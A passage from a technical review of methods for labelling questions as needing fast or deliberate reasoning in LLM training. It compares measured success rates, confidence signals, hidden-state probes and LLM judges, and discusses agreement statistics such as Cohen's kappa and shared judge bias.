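Dividing by tokens, unlike subtracting a penalty for them, can give a question a fast label even when the model usually fails it in fast mode. On mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B used about 10 tokens in fast mode and 377 in normal mode. Suppose it solves a problem once in ten fast attempts and every time in normal mode. The fast mode has a density of 0.1/10 = 0.01 and the normal mode 1/377 ≈ 0.003, so the question gets a fast label. Under the rule for *B*, a gain of 0.9 would easily justify 367 extra tokens at the penalty in the table above. Most mathematics questions in *DynamicMind* still got a normal or slow label, probably because the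 fast mode failed all ten times. But on a multiple-choice question, a model guessing at random among five options has an 89 percent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, which may be enough for a fast label. A smaller *α* would reduce the problem.

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *SynapseRoute*, ran 6,365 multiple-choice medical questions through the fast and deliberate modes of a hybrid Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. If only one mode answered correctly, the question got that mode's label. If both did, they labelled it fast, because that mode is cheaper. If neither did, they dropped it. They labelled 57.8 percent of the questions fast and 34.7 percent deliberate, and dropped 7.5 percent.

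The direct mode always used five tokens, so it was always the shorter one. The rule therefore labels a question fast whenever the model answers it correctly in direct mode. The paper describes no repeated runs, and with a single run a lucky guess can decide the label. For example, a model might only be able to guess among a question's four options in direct mode, but answer correctly 90 percent of the time after reasoning. That question has a *B* of 0.65, but one run in each mode will still label it fast a quarter of the time.

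Some questions are labelled fast because reasoning makes the model's answer worse. In one case, the model had to complete a short statement about the mandibular molar, a tooth in the lower jaw. Its reasoning turned to whether the question was about humans or mammals in general, and this led it away from the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that most such errors occurred on short, direct questions with little context.

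*SynapseRoute* also tests whether a question's text can be used to predict if it needs deliberation, which is the first premise behind LoRA-PAR's labels. A simple classifier given only a numerical representation of the text predicted 74 percent of the measured labels. Labelling every question fast would have matched 62 percent, so the text does contain some information, but much of it may be about which exam the question came from. Nearly 60 percent of the questions from the United States medical licensing exam were deliberate, compared with under 10 percent of those from a Spanish exam. Based on the reported shares, a rule that labelled the American exam deliberate and everything else fast would also have been right about three-quarters of the time. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise types of exam question without learning which individual questions need reasoning.

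In *Learning to Think Fast and Slow for Visual Language Models*, Lin, Chi and colleagues (2025) label questions about images by the average length of the target model's answers over, for example, eight runs. They label a question fast if the average is below 100 tokens and deliberate if it is above 200, and they leave out questions in between. They also leave out questions that the model always or never gets right, since it learns little from these in RL. The resulting set is balanced and contains about 37,500 questions.

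These labels record how a model habitually answers, so a question that it could have answered in one word may be labelled deliberate because the model wrote 250 tokens about it. The labels still carried some information. Training on 10,000 questions labelled this way raised the model's average accuracy over six benchmarks from 67.5 to 70.1 percent. Training with randomly assigned labels raised it to 68.9 percent, which is about half of the improvement.

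Lin and colleagues also forced the trained model to use each mode in turn, which gives an average *B* for each benchmark. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, slow answers were 3.9 points more accurate and 145 tokens longer. On MMBench, which tests general visual understanding, they were 0.7 points more accurate and 75 tokens longer. At a *λ* of 0.0001, the penalty for the extra tokens is 1.45 points on MathVista and 0.75 points on MMBench, so reasoning is worthwhile on MathVista but not quite on MMBench.

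### What a measurement costs

A developer who wants to estimate *B* for one question could run the target model 16 times in each mode. The estimate is the difference between the two success rates, and its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / *n*}

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the true probabilities of success with and without reasoning and *n* is the number of runs per mode. For the question about Ram, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.60, the standard error at 16 runs is 0.16. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.32 either way. An estimate of 0.15 would therefore be compatible with a loss of 0.17 or a gain of 0.47. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 170 runs in each mode.

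Large benefits are easier to detect. For the long sum, the estimate is 0.85, with an interval of about 0.18 either way, so the label is clear. Even if a model fails all 16 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 17 percent.

The number of tokens needed to label a question depends mainly on the length of the reasoning. In *SynapseRoute*, the model averaged 799 tokens per question with thinking and 5 without. At those lengths, 16 runs in each mode use about 12,900 tokens per question, or 129 million for a training set of 10,000 questions. A judge that returns only a label generates a few tokens per question, though a judge such as DeepSeek-R1 may generate hundreds before giving the label.

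The errors do less harm than their size suggests, because when *B* is close to the cost of the tokens, the label is hard to determine but a wrong one loses very little. Wrong labels do the most harm on questions with a large positive or negative *B*, and 16 runs will usually identify those. A developer can save tokens by starting with a few runs and adding more only where the result is unclear. Averages over many questions need even fewer runs per question. With 1,000 questions of one type and a single run of each in both modes, the standard error of the average benefit is at most about 2 percentage points. That is precise enough to choose one label for the whole type, though a single label ignores differences between its questions.

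### Confidence, self-consistency and internal states

Cheaper signals come from what the target model does on a single attempt, or even before it answers. Lewis-Lim and colleagues let a model answer directly and made it reason only if its confidence in that answer was low. They compared four measures of confidence:

- perplexity, which is low when the model gave each token of its answer a high probability
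- margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices
- the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true or false
- a number from 0 to 1 that the model states as its own confidence

No measure was best for all three models. Using the margin, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B could skip reasoning on 32 percent of questions and lose only 0.8 points of accuracy. The margin did not reduce reasoning at all for Qwen3-32B, but the true-or-false test let it skip reasoning on 26 percent of questions for a loss of 1 point. The smaller Qwen3-8B could skip reasoning on 9 percent of questions at best. Stated confidence was almost useless for all three. The researchers also needed a sample of questions with known answers to choose the cutoffs, so the method still requires some checking.

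A model's confidence in its direct answer is a guide to how hard a question is without reasoning, and that difficulty sets an upper limit on *B*. High confidence, if justified, is therefore a good reason to label a question fast. Low confidence is ambiguous, because a model might be equally unsure of an obscure date and the sum of twenty numbers, and only the sum would benefit from reasoning.

Self-consistency is the extent to which a model reaches the same answer when it reasons about a question several times. Li, Hou and colleagues found in *Adaptive Thinking* that low self-consistency indicates questions that need longer reasoning. Measuring it takes several runs, so they trained a small add-on to predict it from the model's hidden states, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The prediction is ready once the model has read the question, before it writes anything. When they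 used the prediction to set the amount of reasoning, the model used 20 to 60 percent fewer thinking tokens at the same accuracy.

Self-consistency also differs from *B*. A model that invents a new date on every attempt has low self-consistency, but longer reasoning won't supply the right date. Self-consistency is high when a model repeats the same mistake every time, even though longer reasoning may still be needed. Self-consistency was useful on the mathematics, science and programming questions that the researchers tested, where the model can often work out an answer it does not remember.

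Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes to predict problem difficulty from the hidden states of 60 models. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a rating from a weighted sum of those states. For problems from an American mathematics competition, rated by how often people solved them, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect ordering. For GSM8K problems, rated by how often language models solved them, the best rank correlation was 0.58.

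These results suggest that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for models, although the two sets of problems also differ greatly. Grade-school problems may vary less in difficulty, which would make them harder to rank. When Lugoloobi and Russell trained a small Qwen model with RL, the probe for human ratings became more accurate and the probe for model ratings became less accurate. They conclude that difficulty ratings based on models' performance go out of date as a model improves. Human ratings are more stable, but they may be less useful for sorting questions, because a problem's difficulty for people does not show whether the target model needs to reason about it.

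### Learning the boundary without labels

If every label is an imperfect substitute for *B* and the target model keeps changing, a developer might do better without labels. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) argue this in *AdaThinking-E* for models that answer questions about documents. In their view, when a person or another model decides in advance which questions need thinking, the labels impose outside assumptions on the target. The target learns to follow the labels and has less chance to learn for itself when thinking helps.

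Wang and colleagues therefore begin with SFT on two responses to every question, one with thinking and one without, so the examples don't favour either mode. The model then has to learn when to use each mode through RL. When they first tried ordinary GRPO, the model soon stopped thinking altogether, as Yang and colleagues' model had done when rewarded for following fixed labels. They attribute this to GRPO spreading the reward over a response, so that each token in a short correct answer gets a larger share than each token in a long one, which favours short answers.

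Their solution is to reward the choice of mode, which the model makes with its first token, separately from the rest of the response. Early in training, the reward favours high entropy, so the model tries both modes about equally often. Later it favours low entropy, so the model settles on one mode for each question. Throughout, the reward for a mode depends on its accuracy relative to the other mode in the current group of attempts.

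This last part is close to a measured label, recalculated each time the model attempts a question. It adapts as the model changes but has the same sampling error. Wang and colleagues give the example of 13 correct answers out of 15 with thinking and 1 out of 1 without. A simple comparison would favour the direct mode based on one answer, so they add a correction for lopsided samples.

The reward also still relies on some outside assumptions. It pushes the model towards thinking when both modes have low accuracy, and towards a direct answer when their accuracies are both moderate or both high. The first rule would encourage the model to waste hundreds of tokens on the obscure date. The developers have replaced opinions about individual questions with general rules about accuracy, which are easier to inspect but can still be wrong.

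Learning the boundary in RL also solves a different problem from LoRA-PAR's, because it teaches a model when to think once it is in use. Huang and colleagues have to divide their questions between SFT and RL before training starts, so they could measure *B* on the untrained model but could not wait to learn it through RL.

The strongest practical argument for judged labels is that they require neither repeated runs nor a way to check answers. Wang and colleagues have to know which answers are correct, and so does anyone who estimates *B* from success rates. That is possible for a sum or a multiple-choice exam, but a request for a poem or for advice on a family dispute has no answer key. Jiang and colleagues' reward model can compare responses to such requests, but it is also a judge, and the target model has to write every response first. A judge that reads only the request can label it without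 any responses. A developer can test such a judge against the target model's results on sums and exam questions, but has no comparable test for requests for poems or advice.

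## Whether a strong model can judge on behalf of a weaker one

Huang and colleagues' role-play prompt relies on a judge being able to decide as the target model would. Specifically, a judge told to act as a target *M* should label question *q* deliberate if *B*(*q*, *M*) > *λT* and fast otherwise. The judge can make some mistakes, but its labels have to fit *M* better than they would without the role. Otherwise, the developer could simply ask how demanding the question is in general.

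Telling a judge to act as a weaker model could affect it in several ways. On the question about Martha, Tim and Harry's apples, the judge might imitate only the weaker model's style and give a terse but correct answer of 19. It might reproduce the weaker model's errors and answer 34, by halving Martha's apples instead of Tim's. Or it might predict the errors without making them, for example by estimating that LLaMA2 7B gets the question right in three direct attempts out of ten.

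A judge doesn't have to make the target's mistakes to predict them, just as a teacher can know which sums a class will get wrong without getting them wrong herself. But it does have to predict how often the target succeeds both with and without reasoning, because *B* is the difference between the two rates. Most of the relevant research tests only whether a judge can predict if a solver will get a question right. That ability is probably necessary for predicting *B*, but it may not be enough.

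### Strong models in the role of students

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 language models on questions from four examinations. Real students had already taken the questions, so the researchers knew how difficult each one was. The models saw the correct answer when rating each question's difficulty, much as LoRA-PAR's judges see an answer. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the ratings and the real difficulties, where 0 means no relationship.

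The 21 models included LLaMA2 7B and versions of the two judges that Huang and colleagues name:

| Examination | Questions | Mean of 21 models | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B | LLaMA2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
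| Average | | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

The best average was 0.44, from GPT-4.1. The newer GPT-5 scored 0.34, so a better problem-solver was not always a better judge of difficulty.

These correlations are low for a method that has to give each question one of two labels. Suppose a developer splits the questions at the median, once by rated difficulty and once by real difficulty. If both follow a bell curve and have an ordinary correlation of *r*, the two sets of labels match on a proportion

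1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

of the questions. A rank correlation of 0.28 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.29 and a match of 59 percent, when chance alone would give 50 percent. DeepSeek-R1's 0.40 corresponds to 64 percent.

The researchers also told the models to solve the questions as weak, average or strong students. This did not make strong models fail like weak students, and accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. DeepSeek-R1 solved 91.4 percent of the SAT mathematics questions without a role and 91.9 percent as a weak student. QwQ-32B fell from 95.3 to 94.3 percent.

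A judge could still predict failures that it can't reproduce, so the difficulty ratings are better evidence about labelling. Assigning a single role moved these ratings closer to the real difficulties or further away, depending on the model and the examination.

Averaging each model's ratings over the roles worked better, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, DeepSeek-R1's from 0.40 to 0.47, and the mean for all 21 models from 0.28 to 0.35. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to noise reduction rather than successful simulation. Each rating contains some random error, which partly cancels in an average. This explanation fits the erratic effect of single roles. A developer could check it by averaging the same number of repeated ratings without any role. If the gain were as large, the roles would have contributed nothing. LoRA-PAR gives each judge only one role, so its judges don't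 get this benefit individually.

Li and colleagues also averaged ratings across models, adding the models in order from best to worst. On SAT mathematics, the correlation rose from 0.56 with one model to 0.66 with fourteen, then fell as they added weaker models. On the medical examination, it began to fall almost immediately. The researchers needed the real difficulties to rank the models, and a developer with unlabelled questions does not have them.

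### Whether ratings reflect the judge's own errors

A judge might rate questions by what it finds hard itself. Li and colleagues tested this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that the model rated a randomly chosen question it answered wrongly as harder than a randomly chosen question it answered correctly, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that the model rated every question it answered wrongly as harder than every question it answered correctly.

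The mean AUROC was 0.56. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.61, QwQ-32B scored 0.62, and GPT-5 scored highest at 0.67. The models were rating difficulty for students, so the result does not show that they would do as badly if asked to rate difficulty for themselves. The strongest models also made few errors to predict, with GPT-5 getting only about 36 of the 667 medical questions wrong.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, but most could distinguish their likely successes from their likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models did improve.

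Even perfect knowledge of its own errors would only help a strong judge a little, because a judge that finds nearly every question easy can't use its failures to rank questions by difficulty. On the medical examination, more than 90 percent of the models solved 70 percent of the questions in the hardest third for students.

### Newer judges and other ways of asking

Newer models rank difficulty somewhat better. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested twelve models on 201 of the medical questions Li and colleagues used. Claude Opus 5 reached a rank correlation of 0.44 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.39, compared with GPT-5's 0.36 on the full set.

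The ratings were still far too low. The models had to give each question's difficulty as a percentile, so accurate ratings would average about 50. GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 19 and never exceeded 68. A judge that assigns one of two labels must rank questions correctly and also put the cutoff in the right place. If it overestimates the solver's ability, it will label too many questions fast, even if its ranking is perfect.

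Xiong and colleagues then tried to teach the models from real results. Claude Opus 5 read 466 other questions with their measured difficulties and wrote a guide to what makes a question hard. When it used the guide to place questions in five broad bands of difficulty, its agreement with the real bands rose from 0.20 to 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its ranking of the questions did not improve, and the other four commercial models ranked them less accurately with the guide. Information about real failures may therefore help a judge set a cutoff without helping it decide which of two questions is harder.

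Judges may predict difficulty better when they compare two questions than when they rate one at a time. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), Xiong, Walker and Jiang asked judges which of two questions examinees would find harder and combined the results into a ranking. With Google's Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the correlation on the medical licensing questions was 0.42, up from 0.35 for ratings of one question at a time. The method used 13,520 pairs, each judged in both orders, though 10 to 15 comparisons per question would have achieved most of the gain. LoRA-PAR's judges see one question at a time. If they ranked questions instead, the developer would still have to choose the cutoff for labelling a question deliberate.

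### Roles as a source of variance

A role can change a model's opinions even when it has little effect on the model's ability to solve problems. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of judgments business researchers ask language models to make, such as opinions on start-ups. The results moved by 12 to 85 percentage points when the researchers changed the model, the wording of the prompt, the definition of what to assess, or the context, which they define as including the model's assigned role.

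Their findings show that a role is one of several choices that can change the label given to the same item. They don't show how often a role makes a judge wrong, because an opinion on a start-up usually has no correct answer to check it against. LoRA-PAR's role-play prompt may change many labels without bringing them closer to what LLaMA2 7B needs. To find out, a developer would have to compare the labels given with and without the role against LLaMA2 7B's own results.

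Camuffo and colleagues also cite Doshi and colleagues (2025), who found that single judgments of business models were often inconsistent, but that averages over several language models, prompts and roles came closer to the judgments of human experts. GPT-5's improvement in rating examination questions follows the same pattern. Both results support averaging over several roles, not relying on one role to represent one target.

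### Answering questions in the role

The best evidence for role-play comes from an experiment in which models answered questions as students instead of rating their difficulty. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from American national tests for grades 4, 8 and 12. A model answered each question as up to 300 simulated students at four skill levels. They estimated how easy the question was from the proportion of simulated students who answered it correctly.

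These estimates correlated with real students' results at 0.40 to 0.78, depending on the model and grade. Combining three Gemma models raised the correlation to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades. When the researchers instead asked models what percentage of students would answer correctly, the correlations were between −0.14 and 0.14. These direct estimates were much worse than the ratings of SAT mathematics questions that Li and colleagues collected, perhaps because the tests and prompts differed.

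Role-play may have succeeded here because Acquaye and colleagues described each skill level in detail, using the definitions published for the national tests. Li and colleagues deliberately left the models to decide what a weak student was like. LoRA-PAR's prompt is similarly vague about LLaMA2 7B's abilities.

Another reason is that some of the models were weak themselves. Gemma-2-9B, which solved 72 percent of the questions without a role, simulated students better in most cases than Qwen2.5-32B, which solved 93 percent. Gemma's own errors may have supplied part of the simulation. Lower accuracy didn't always come with better simulation, though, since Llama-3-8B solved 81 percent but produced some of the lowest correlations.

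The simulated students missed many of the same questions as real ones but often chose different wrong answers. Their most popular wrong answer matched the real students' on only 31 to 47 percent of questions. This is a serious weakness for a teacher studying misconceptions, but not for labelling, which depends only on whether the answer is right.

Simulating students makes sense because testing real ones takes weeks and can cost thousands of dollars, but a developer can run LLaMA2 7B directly. Asking a larger model for hundreds of simulated answers would usually cost more than collecting 16 real answers from the smaller model in each mode, and the labels would be less reliable.

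### Predicting another language model

Imitating human students tests LoRA-PAR's premise only indirectly, because LoRA-PAR's judges have to imitate a language model. Imitating a model could be easier than imitating a student, since language models learn from similar text and fail on many of the same questions, or harder, since far more has been written about students' mistakes than about LLaMA2 7B's. Lugoloobi and Russell found that hidden states represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for other models, which suggests that imitating a model is harder.

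*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Two models that each answer 70 percent of questions correctly, and whose errors are independent, would agree 58 percent of the time.

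The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using the hidden states of either the target or another model that had read the same question. Across all questions, the other model's hidden states were usually about as informative as the target's. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, the target's own hidden states gave a small advantage for facts and none for mathematics. The classifiers were much less accurate on these questions, where a judge most needs to set aside its own ability.

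Strong judges and LLaMA2 7B disagree much more often. In Li and colleagues' results, LLaMA2 7B solved 23.0 percent of the SAT mathematics questions and DeepSeek-R1 solved 91.4 percent, so on at least 68 percent of the test, DeepSeek-R1 must have succeeded where LLaMA2 7B failed. If DeepSeek-R1 judged questions for LLaMA2 7B by its own success, it would be wrong about most of them.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether one language model can predict another's success on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Without training, Qwen2.5-7B predicted Llama3.1-8B's successes with an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance, while Llama3.1-8B predicted Qwen2.5-7B's with an AUROC of 0.66.

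They then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 examples of the other's real successes and failures. Given only the question, the AUROC rose to 0.70 for predictions about Llama3.1-8B and 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B. Models trained on their own records did about as well, at 0.73 for both. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for predictions of how a model's behaviour would change under a different prompt. A model trained on data about another model matched one trained on the same data about itself.

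An outside judge that has learned from the target's record is therefore at little disadvantage, but its predictions are still weak for labelling individual questions. After the same kind of training, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's success or failure correctly on 78.2 percent of questions. Llama3-70B answered about 78 percent of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been about as accurate. The predictions did contain some information about which questions Llama3-70B was more likely to get wrong (AUROC 0.75).

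Putting examples in the prompt is an easier way to give a judge the target's record. Xiao and colleagues gave a judge five similar questions that the target had already attempted, with its answers and whether they were correct. This raised Qwen3-32B's AUROC for Gemma3-27B from 0.73 to 0.80, but it did not help the smaller Qwen3-8B. The judge could also check the target's answer to the new question for mistakes, whereas LoRA-PAR's judges have no answer from the target.

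Routing is a practical version of the same problem. A router reads a request and chooses which of several models should answer it. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) tested eight language models as routers for programming tasks, and all of them did worse than a simple reference rule. Claude Opus 4.6 did worst at routing, although it was the best of the eight at programming. Adding three examples to the prompt helped some models slightly.

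*The Routing Plateau* (2026) offers an explanation based on twelve routers. The routers mostly learn which models are strong overall, and their choices change little on questions that only a few models can answer. A judge acting as LLaMA2 7B could similarly label more questions deliberate because the model is weak overall, yet be poor at identifying which questions the model needs to reason about.

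*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) found related problems in commercial routers, which often fail to account for a question's difficulty. The researchers built a router without this and other faults, but it was not better than random choice by a statistically significant margin. They expect routing to become harder as cheap models improve, because requests will give less indication of whether a cheap model will fail.

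A developer who can run the target may get better predictions from the target's own hidden states. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes on hidden states to predict success at mathematics and programming before a model writes its answer. The target has to read every question but only has to generate text for those used to train the probes.

A developer could also train the judge on the target's past results, alone or combined with those of other models. Xiao and colleagues trained one predictor on the results of eight models. Given only the questions, it was about two percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on a single model, because the models had difficulty with many of the same questions. To use this method for fast and deliberate labels, a developer would need to run the target on a sample of questions with and without reasoning, then train the judge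 to predict the difference in results. The judge could then label the remaining questions without role-play.

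## Agreement and shared bias among model judges

Agreement among judges is a convenient test of label quality because a developer can check it without running the target model or knowing any answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, treats a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence and a two-to-one split as medium-confidence. But judges can also agree by chance or because they make the same mistake.

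### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the proportion of questions to which two judges give the same label. If both judges use one label most of the time, raw agreement will be high even if they assign the labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned the two labels at random, in the same proportions as it actually used them. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

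Suppose two judges each label 1,000 questions, call 90 percent of them deliberate, and agree on 86 percent:

| | Judge 2: deliberate | Judge 2: fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: deliberate | 830 | 70 | 900 |
| Judge 1: fast | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

By chance, the two judges would agree on deliberate for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of questions and on fast for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, so *p*ₑ is 82 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. If each judge had used the two labels equally often, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

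In a set such as GSM8K, most problems take several steps, so judges that follow LoRA-PAR's criteria will probably label most of it deliberate. Their raw agreement will then be high whether or not they can identify the exceptions. In the table, Judge 2 also labels as fast only 30 of the 100 questions that Judge 1 labels fast, compared with the 10 expected from random labelling. A developer who chose Judge 2 instead of Judge 1 would replace 70 percent of the questions used for SFT.

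Kappa is also sensitive to small changes in agreement when one label is rare. In a sample of 100 questions, if the judges kept the same label proportions but agreed on 90 questions instead of 86, kappa would double to 0.44. Publishing the full table of counts avoids this problem because it shows readers how often the judges agree on each label.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger panels. It takes the proportion of judge pairs that agree on each question and averages this over all questions. In the invented vote on Martha, Tim and Harry's apples, three judges chose deliberate and two chose fast. Five judges form ten pairs, of which three agree on deliberate and one on fast, so the agreement on that question is 40 percent. The chance level comes from the label proportions of the whole panel, and the correction for chance is the same as Cohen's.

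Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, as 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing labels, which is useful when a judge sometimes fails to return one. It can also weight a disagreement between scores of 1 and 5 more heavily than one between 1 and 2, which suits graded scales such as the one in *Pangu Embedded*.

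### Repeated runs, reworded prompts and different judges

A judge may change its label when a developer reruns or rewords the prompt, and two judges may disagree even on identical prompts. A developer needs to test for each kind of inconsistency separately, because a judge can give the same label on every run and still disagree with every other judge.

*ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) uses a two-stage vote to separate run-to-run variation from differences between models. Three models classified 17,654 comments from peer reviews of machine-learning papers, mainly by whether each comment assesses a paper's claims and methods or judges the value of its contribution. Each model labelled every comment three times. Its most common label for a comment became its vote, and the most common vote across the three models became the final label.

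A single vote over all nine labels could give a different result from the two-stage vote. Suppose one model labels a question deliberate in all three runs, and the other two each label it fast twice and deliberate once. The single vote gives deliberate by five to four, but the two-stage vote gives fast by two models to one, because each model gets one vote however consistent its runs are.

On the main task, Fleiss's kappa across repeated runs of the same model was 0.78 for Nemotron 3 Super, 0.84 for Qwen 3.5 and 0.96 for Gemma 4. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models was 0.75 to 0.77. The gap between within-model and between-model agreement was much larger on a finer question, whether a reviewer had backed up a value judgment with evidence. Kappa was 0.86 across Gemma's runs but only 0.21 to 0.48 between models. Na and Kim suggest that each model applies its own threshold. Running one judge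 repeatedly would not reveal a difference in thresholds, because every run would apply the same one.

Run-to-run changes also tend to be concentrated in certain questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two judges changed their verdicts when they repeated the same evaluation. The average flip rate was 2.9 percent on 14 of the 29 questions, mostly about knowledge, role-play and extracting information, and 23.6 percent on the other 15, mostly about coding, writing and reasoning. Some of this gap is built in because the paper divided the questions by their flip rates, but the result suggests that an average can hide questions on which a single run is unreliable.

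In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) measured the effect of the prompt by asking ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 1 to 10. They used up to eight prompts, some of which included examples, assigned a role or told the model to reason first. For a typical question, GPT-4o's ratings varied more across prompts (standard deviation 1.60) than the real difficulties, calculated from students' results, varied across all the questions (about 1.19). For DeepSeek-R1, one of LoRA-PAR's judges, the standard deviation across prompts was 1.04.

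LoRA-PAR reports none of these measurements. Huang and colleagues publish one prompt and describe one label from each judge, so it is unknown how many of their labels would stay the same on a second run or with a reworded prompt.

### Why agreement does not establish validity

Validity is how well labels match the property they are meant to record, which here is whether the target model should reason before it answers. Judges' random errors, which go in either direction, reduce validity, and so does bias, which is error in a consistent direction. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that checked whether answers contained required elements. It accepted 10.4 percent of absent elements and rejected only 0.1 percent of present ones, so it was biased towards leniency.

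Voting reduces random error but can't remove a bias that the judges share. Suppose judge *j* estimates the benefit of deliberation as

*B* + *b* + *eⱼ*

where *B* is the true benefit, *b* is a bias common to all the judges, and *eⱼ* is the judge's own random error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. Let *B* be 0.10 and the cost of the extra tokens 0.03, so the right label is deliberate. If all the judges overestimate the target model's direct answers and *b* is −0.09, their estimates centre on 0.01, which is below the cost. Most judges will label the question fast, and adding more of them only makes a fast majority more certain.

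Judges can also make the same mistakes on particular questions without having a general bias. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones because of such errors.

Real outcomes directly test whether agreement indicates validity. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had language models predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users and measures which does better. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real results. The paper advises developers to compare these two kinds of agreement before attaching any meaning to a consensus.

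*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar gap when three models and three people assessed legal reasoning about human-rights cases. On comprehensiveness, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people. Each model's scores correlated weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. This is weaker evidence of a shared error, because the people barely agreed with each other, which makes their average a poor standard.

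Using very different judges may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that both made many of the same errors. The paper's possible explanations include similar training, overly literal reading and conventions that the instructions left out. If the instructions cause the errors, every judge that receives them may make the same ones.

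Researchers sometimes still treat agreement between judges as evidence of validity. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal tasks, four judges ranked the tested models almost identically, and the paper takes this as a sign that the judges were responding to real differences in quality. That may be true, but a shared preference for long answers could also produce nearly identical rankings.

*ReviewMap* shows how a shared bias can affect the rarer label. Five people labelled 470 comments that Na and Kim had set aside for testing. Two panels of models labelled the same comments, one with the three models above and the other with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The human majority classed 51 comments as judgments of value, while both panels classed 75 that way. The panels' kappa with each other was 0.84, but their kappas with the human majority were only 0.63 and 0.69. A developer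 who checked one panel against the other would therefore have overestimated how well the panel matched people.

The human labels are also open to dispute. The five people had a raw agreement of 88.1 percent but a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.55, because about 86 percent of the comments belonged to one class. The panels agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another, and on comments where all five people agreed, each panel matched them about 97 percent of the time. Even among trained annotators with detailed guidelines, agreement varies widely by task. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Fleiss's kappa for five professionals that ranged from 0.39 for judging the privacy of medical information to 0.84 for sorting billing queries.

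A developer can measure how much reasoning helps a model on questions with a known answer, so whether the model needs to reason is less a matter of opinion than how to interpret a reviewer's comment. Without such measurements, even perfect agreement among LoRA-PAR's judges could mean only that they interpret "multi-step" the same way.

### How judges rate difficulty

No comparable study has tested fast and deliberate labels against measured benefit, so the nearest evidence comes from ratings of difficulty.

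Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, asked GPT-4o to label 1,825 LeetCode programming problems Easy, Medium or Hard. Its labels matched LeetCode's own on 37.75 percent of them. Only 385 of the problems were Hard, so at least 720 of the others must have had the same label, either Easy or Medium. Giving every problem that label would have matched LeetCode's on at least 39 percent.

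GPT-4o's errors were strongly biased. It labelled 321 of the 385 Hard problems as Easy, 43 as Medium and 21 as Hard. It also wrote 385 new problems that were meant to be Hard, and later labelled 384 of them as Medium. A consistent misunderstanding of LeetCode's scale would not explain both results.

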